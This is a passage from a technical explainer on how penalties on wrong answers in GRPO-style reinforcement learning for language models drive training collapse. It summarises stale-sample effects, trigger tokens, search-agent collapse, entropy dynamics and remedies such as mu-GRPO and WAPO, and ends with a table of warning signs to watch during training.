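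| Penalties in the next step | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| From the old batch | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| From the old batch, tapered | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| From fresh answers | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

With the old batch, C becomes more likely even though the trainer penalizes it. Most of the penalties still fall on A, which the model has nearly stopped giving, and they raise C's logit the most because C is now the most likely answer. Fresh answers correct this because C makes up 60% of them and is therefore penalized more often. The third row uses the taper from Le Roux and colleagues, which weakens the penalty on an answer that has become less likely. The penalties on A shrink to 15% of full strength, and C stops gaining.

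A more general formula shows when this can happen. Let $q_j$ be answer $j$'s share of the old batch, $r_j$ its reward, $R$ the batch's average reward and $b$ a baseline that the trainer subtracts from every reward. Leaving aside ratios and clipping, an average step moves the logit by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,\big[\,q_j\,(r_j - b) - p(j)\,(R - b)\,\big]$$

On fresh answers, $q_j = p(j)$ and the baseline cancels. On stale answers, it has a large effect, and the direction depends on whether $b$ is below or above $R$. If $b$ is below $R$, the last term acts as a brake, because it pushes down hardest on whichever answer has become most likely. If $b$ is above $R$, the same term pushes the most likely answer up, whether it is right or wrong. The example is in this second case, because it has rewards of 0 and −1 and no baseline, so $b$ is 0 and $R$ is −0.74. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward,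 which puts $b$ at the boundary between the two cases, where the last term provides no brake.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE* (AsymRE), which Arnal and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the baseline slightly below the average reward. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, subtracting the average gives coefficients of +0.75 and −0.25. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes them to +0.85 and −0.15. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that the AsymRE update is the ordinary update plus a term that trains the model to imitate all its old answers, including the wrong ones. Arnal and colleagues justified the lower baseline by analysing multi-armed bandits, a simplified setting where the learner makes a single choice instead of writing a sequence.

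*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an off-policy comparison in which AsymRE averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4. The practical gain was uneven, with AsymRE nine points ahead on MATH500, a 500-problem test, but four points behind on AIME 2025.

Le Roux and colleagues argue that early stopping, baselines and KL terms all help by reducing or removing the effect of wrong answers on training, which also limits how much the model can learn from old data.

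*ASymPO* (2026) needs no record of the old probabilities. It divides each answer's loss by the answer's current average negative log-probability per token. A wrong answer whose tokens average 10% probability gets about 1/22 the weight of one whose tokens average 90%. It scales correct answers the same way, so rare successes also get smaller updates.

### An early warning and the tokens after it

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested how stale the answers can get by taking 1,024 updates per batch instead of GRPO's usual four or so. With the standard limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving early because clipping removed the gradient from a growing share of tokens. With limits of 0 and 5, it learned quickly and then collapsed. A lower limit of 0 never stops a penalty, because the ratio can't fall below 0.

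In the runs that collapsed, the average ratio on tokens from wrong answers fell sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to one. Tian and colleagues therefore looked for *trigger tokens*, which are tokens in wrong answers whose ratio has dropped below 0.0001. A token that had a probability of 50% when the model wrote it becomes a trigger when its probability falls below 0.005%. A token that was always that unlikely does not count, because its probability has not fallen far enough.

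Penalties on these tokens may cause the collapse. Tian and colleagues tested this by excluding different parts of the wrong answers from training.

| Hidden from training | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Trigger tokens only | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer, if it contains a trigger | Stable |

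The trigger tokens do little damage because GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio, which is almost zero for a trigger. But the model predicts each later token from the text before it, including the trigger. The token after the trigger may therefore be as predictable as ever, in which case its ratio is close to one and it gets the full penalty.

The ratio for a stretch of text is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the trigger's ratio is 0.0001 and the others are 1, the model is now 10,000 times less likely to reach the words after the trigger, but GRPO still penalizes them as if that likelihood hadn't changed. Like gradient ascent on a forget set, these penalties act on text the model has almost stopped writing, but they can still change text it does write.

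Tian and colleagues prove that the mismatch between old and current text can become arbitrarily large even when the later tokens' own ratios look normal. They have no proof that this mismatch causes collapse, only evidence from the masking experiment, which they ran on one model.

Their method, μ-GRPO, uses the looser limits and drops any wrong answer that contains a trigger. It samples only four batches over 4,096 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and total training time.

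| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 | Hours, GRPO with 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

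Stale answers are evidently still useful if the trainer removes the harmful ones, which are rare. The rule discarded between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average. Raising the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.1, which discards more tokens, lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.0 to 45.2. Correct answers need a limit as well, because accuracy fell to 43.6 without the upper limit on the ratio, which applies only to them. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, so they would not show a decline late in training.

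When Tian and colleagues ran the same method with four updates per batch, no answer triggered the rule. Trigger tokens therefore indicate staleness, and a trainer who samples often can't use them to detect other problems.

### Correct steps inside wrong answers

The work in a wrong answer is often mostly correct. In one example from *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, a model has to count the odd primes below 30. It lists the primes correctly, but leaves 29 out of its list of odd numbers and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes the correct list of primes along with the mistake.

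To measure the harm, the researchers sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update and recorded how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. It barely rose on some questions and fell on others, an effect the researchers call *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they repeated the update without penalizing wrong answers, the log-probability rose much more on most of these questions. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format.

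Penalties did not always hurt. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correct answers to some questions gained more with penalties than without them.

The remedy is to score each token of a wrong answer by how much penalizing it would lower the correct ones. For token $k'$ the score is

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},\, h_{k'}\rangle$$

where $i$ runs over the correct answers and $k$ over their tokens. The vectors $h$ are the model's feature vectors at those positions, and $\alpha$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. This resembles the first term of the CHES score for preference pairs, but it rates single tokens and keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to 1. In the prime-number example, high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to correct steps. The method weakens the penalty on tokens above a threshold.

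In the one-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens increased the gains of correct answers, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. This is good evidence that the score finds the right tokens, but the evidence that removing their penalty produces better models is weaker. In full training runs, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 41.1 to 41.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 33.9 to 36.3 for Qwen2.5-3B. The larger gain came entirely from two small tests, where the model solved five more AMC problems and one more AIME problem. Its scores on MATH500 and Olympiad problems fell.

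Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on correct answers alone gave a score of 39.8, which is 1.3 points below GRPO. So a larger increase in the probability of one batch's correct answers does not necessarily produce a better model.

### How search agents collapse

Shared steps appear to do more damage in agents that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, several of the same researchers (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train four versions of Qwen2.5 to answer questions by querying a search engine. All four collapsed within 300 training steps.

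In one run, the log-probability of correct answers stayed flat at first, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120. The reward rose during both periods. Around step 120, the log-probability dropped steeply, the gradients surged and training failed. In a one-update test like the earlier one, the log-probability of the correct answer fell for more than half of the questions during the steep phase.

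A search agent usually starts by writing a query. GRPO penalizes even a good query when the final answer is wrong. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers followed a first query that returned the same documents as a correct answer's query. The log-probability of the first query fell faster than that of the next action, and the model eventually wrote random tokens.

This overlap alone shouldn't make good queries less likely. The total reward and total penalty in a GRPO group are equal, so if every correct answer and 60% of the wrong ones began with the same query, that query would still get a net reward, equal to 40% of the total. Deng and colleagues point to a second factor, the low probability of the wrong answers, since penalties push harder on unlikely tokens. Text from the search engine adds to the problem because the model is less certain of what to write after text it didn't produce.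 As its confidence falls, the penalties push harder, which lowers its confidence further.

They add a term to the loss that penalizes the model for lowering the probability of a good action. For each query or other action in an answer with a coefficient of zero or more, the term is

$$\lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k)\big)$$

and it applies only if the action as a whole has become less likely. With $\lambda = 0.01$, collapse moved from about step 200 to step 220. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the run was still stable at step 500. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the share of exact answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 39.6% to 48.3%, and the lower figure is already GRPO's best checkpoint before its collapse.

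This method keeps every penalty on wrong answers, so the penalties don't have to cause collapse. The result also supports the idea that collapse is driven by falling probabilities of correct actions. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the added term limits how much the model changes in general, much as a KL term would.

### When penalties outweigh rewards

Some trainers make penalties stronger than rewards to keep answers varied. When Yu and colleagues divided the coefficients of correct answers by ten, pass@k improved, but the runs could become unstable late in training.

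With two correct answers out of eight, this change makes the coefficients sum to −3.1 instead of zero, so the logit of every answer missing from the sample rises by 3.1 times its probability. This helps correct answers that the model has not yet tried, but it helps a likely mistake more if that mistake is also missing. Fresh samples will usually include the mistake, and training will penalize it, so the imbalance is more dangerous when samples are few or old.

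Yu and colleagues therefore adjust the balance between rewards and penalties during training, so that penalties dominate while the model is weak and the balance is restored as it improves. They multiply the coefficients of correct answers by $\min(1, \omega/\alpha)$, where $\omega$ is the batch's average reward and $\alpha$ is a setting. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a model that solves 20% of its attempts would get rewards at 40% of full strength, and a model that solves half or more would get them in full.

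Training combined this rule, which weights penalties according to average reward, with a schedule that moves from easy to hard problems. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@1 of 78.3, compared with 76.5 under GRPO, and a pass@256 of 96.5, compared with 95.0. Entropy levelled off after an initial drop. One concern is that when a run begins to fail, its average reward falls and the rule shifts weight back to the penalties.

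### Random text and repetition

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of collapse. In high-entropy collapse, the model drifts into varied text unrelated to the task. In low-entropy collapse, it repeats the same malformed text.

They trace the difference to how likely each trained token was. They count a token as likely if its probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. The same sum determines which other tokens gain probability when one is penalized. They then trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems using only one kind of token at a time.

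| Tokens used in training | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likely tokens in correct answers | Fell | Stable, but soon stopped improving |
| Unlikely tokens in correct answers | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Likely tokens in wrong answers | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Unlikely tokens in wrong answers | Fell | Improved at first, then collapsed into repetition |

An answer can have a fairly high probability and still count as "unlikely". In the four-answer example, the dividing line is 0.44, so only A counts as likely. One step against B, which has a probability of 0.25, cuts entropy from 0.97 to 0.68, a larger drop than the step against D caused.

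The second row shows that rewarding a model can also make it collapse. Rewarding only rare successes takes probability from the model's usual words and raises some rare alternatives. When YSS and colleagues trained on all tokens from correct answers, the two effects offset each other and the run was stable. When they trained on all tokens from wrong answers, the reward rose quickly but the run later collapsed. They suspect that the likely tokens caused this, because a run trained on likely tokens from both correct and wrong answers also collapsed.

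### Do penalties preserve entropy or destroy it?

Published results seem to conflict on how negative updates affect entropy. Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training kept entropy close to the base model's, while rejection sampling tends to reduce it. But *BAPO* (2025) reports that admitting more penalized tokens made entropy collapse faster and lowered performance.

The penalized tokens differed in probability. *BAPO* lowered the limit at which clipping stops a penalty, which extended penalties to more low-probability tokens. Zhu and colleagues penalized fairly recent answers, and most tokens that a model samples are ones to which it gave a high probability. YSS and colleagues confirmed in three models that high-probability tokens were much more common than low-probability ones. Penalizing high-probability tokens flattens the distribution, while penalizing low-probability tokens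 sharpens it, as in the squeezing effect.

The same account explains why entropy rose and the run collapsed when YSS and colleagues tightened the clipping limit on penalties in SmolLM3-3B, a change that ought to have made training safer. Probability ratios vary most among unlikely tokens, so a tighter limit mainly removes the penalties that lower entropy and leaves those that raise it. When *BAPO* loosened the limit, entropy fell.

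The single-token evidence is fairly strong. The entropy changes in the table above went in the predicted directions on both SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, and Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they strengthened penalties on likely or unlikely tokens. YSS and colleagues prove the direction of the entropy change only for one small step, and only for all unlikely tokens and the most likely one. Other likely tokens can be exceptions. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, penalizing the middle one slightly lowers entropy, even though 0.40 is just above the dividing line of 0.39.

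The explanation is plausible only for stale data. A token that was likely when the model wrote it may be unlikely after many updates, so penalizing the same answer could first raise entropy and later lower it. The masking experiment by Tian and colleagues tracked accuracy and ratios, which can't show whether entropy rose and then fell.

Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse of their search agents to penalties on unlikely wrong answers, yet entropy surged before the collapse. Both can be true because the probability above which penalizing a token raises entropy depends on the other tokens' probabilities. If one token has a probability of 0.90, another at 0.05 is far below this threshold. If 95 others have 0.01 each, the threshold is about 0.01, and a token at 0.05 counts as likely. As a model becomes less certain, more of its penalized tokens exceed the threshold, and penalizing them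 raises entropy further. This would produce the runaway growth that Deng and colleagues observed, but nobody has tested whether it did.

### Dropping the wrong answers

YSS and colleagues conclude that the safest simple rule is to discard all penalties. Their method, *winner advantage policy optimization* (WAPO), is GRPO with every negative coefficient set to zero. Unlike RAFT, when rewards are 1 and 0, it weights each correct answer by one minus the group's success rate. The weight is 0.75 if two of eight attempts succeed, 0.125 if seven do, and zero if all do, so training doesn't keep reinforcing answers to problems the model always solves.

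The table compares WAPO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio for the whole answer. HotpotQA and OTT-QA require several searches per question. Each cell gives the best score among the other three methods, followed by WAPO's score.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | 27.6 / 37.4 | 32.6 / 29.6 | 10.5 / 13.7 |
| HotpotQA | 41.3 / 45.8 | 42.4 / 43.6 | 24.4 / 34.9 |
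| MATH-500 | 79.5 / 78.9 | 75.9 / 74.9 | 67.2 / 66.9 |
| NuminaMath | 65.2 / 62.0 | 58.8 / 57.6 | 44.3 / 42.8 |

WAPO beat the best of three rivals in five of six comparisons on search tasks, two of them by about ten points, and none of its runs collapsed. In mathematics it lost all six, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Choosing the best rival for each comparison slightly favours the rivals. These results make sense if penalties carry useful information but are too dangerous to use in long tasks, where it is hard to tell from a wrong final answer which step was wrong.

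On new problems, WAPO fell further behind GRPO at pass@1. After training on NuminaMath, Qwen3-4B scored 45.1 on AIME 2025 with GRPO and 36.4 with WAPO (38.4 in another of the paper's tables). At pass@32, WAPO led by 76.7 to 70.0, which is 23 problems solved against 21. The model trained with WAPO evidently kept its answers varied without penalties, unlike the one in the positive-only run by Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because WAPO gives easy problems less weight.

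The GRPO runs that WAPO was compared with had almost no protection against large penalties. YSS and colleagues set GRPO's clipping constant to 9 instead of the usual 0.2 because 9 worked best in their tuning, and at that value the lower limit never applies. Their results therefore support dropping penalties over leaving them nearly unrestrained, but don't show how WAPO compares with the targeted remedies for stale or shared tokens.

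### What to watch during training

Reward is a late indicator of collapse. In the search run described above, it kept rising for about 60 steps after the correct answers had begun to lose probability. Answer length and the share of valid searches were also poor indicators, staying nearly constant as entropy surged. The quantities below are more informative.

| Quantity | Warning sign | When it appears |
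|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of correct answers | Flat or falling while reward rises | About 60 steps before the steep decline in one search run |
| Average ratio on tokens in wrong answers | Falls well below one | Before collapse in runs on stale data |
| Wrong answers with a token ratio below 0.0001 | Their share grows | Absent in a mathematics run with four updates per batch |
| Entropy | A surge, or a steady fall towards zero | Before collapse in search runs; the direction suggests the form |
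| Sum of the coefficients in each group | Strongly negative | From the start, if the trainer shrinks the rewards |
| Size of the gradient | A sudden jump | During the final acceleration |
| Sampled answers | Irrelevant words or repetition | Sometimes before the reward reaches zero |

None of these signs has a threshold that researchers have checked across many models, so a trainer has to compare each run with an earlier stable one. Falling ratios are a reason to sample fresh answers or drop the stale ones. If entropy surges, the trainer should first check the penalties on likely tokens, and tightening the clipping limit may make the surge worse. If entropy is falling towards zero, the trainer should check penalties on unlikely tokens and rewards for answers the model already gives nearly every time.
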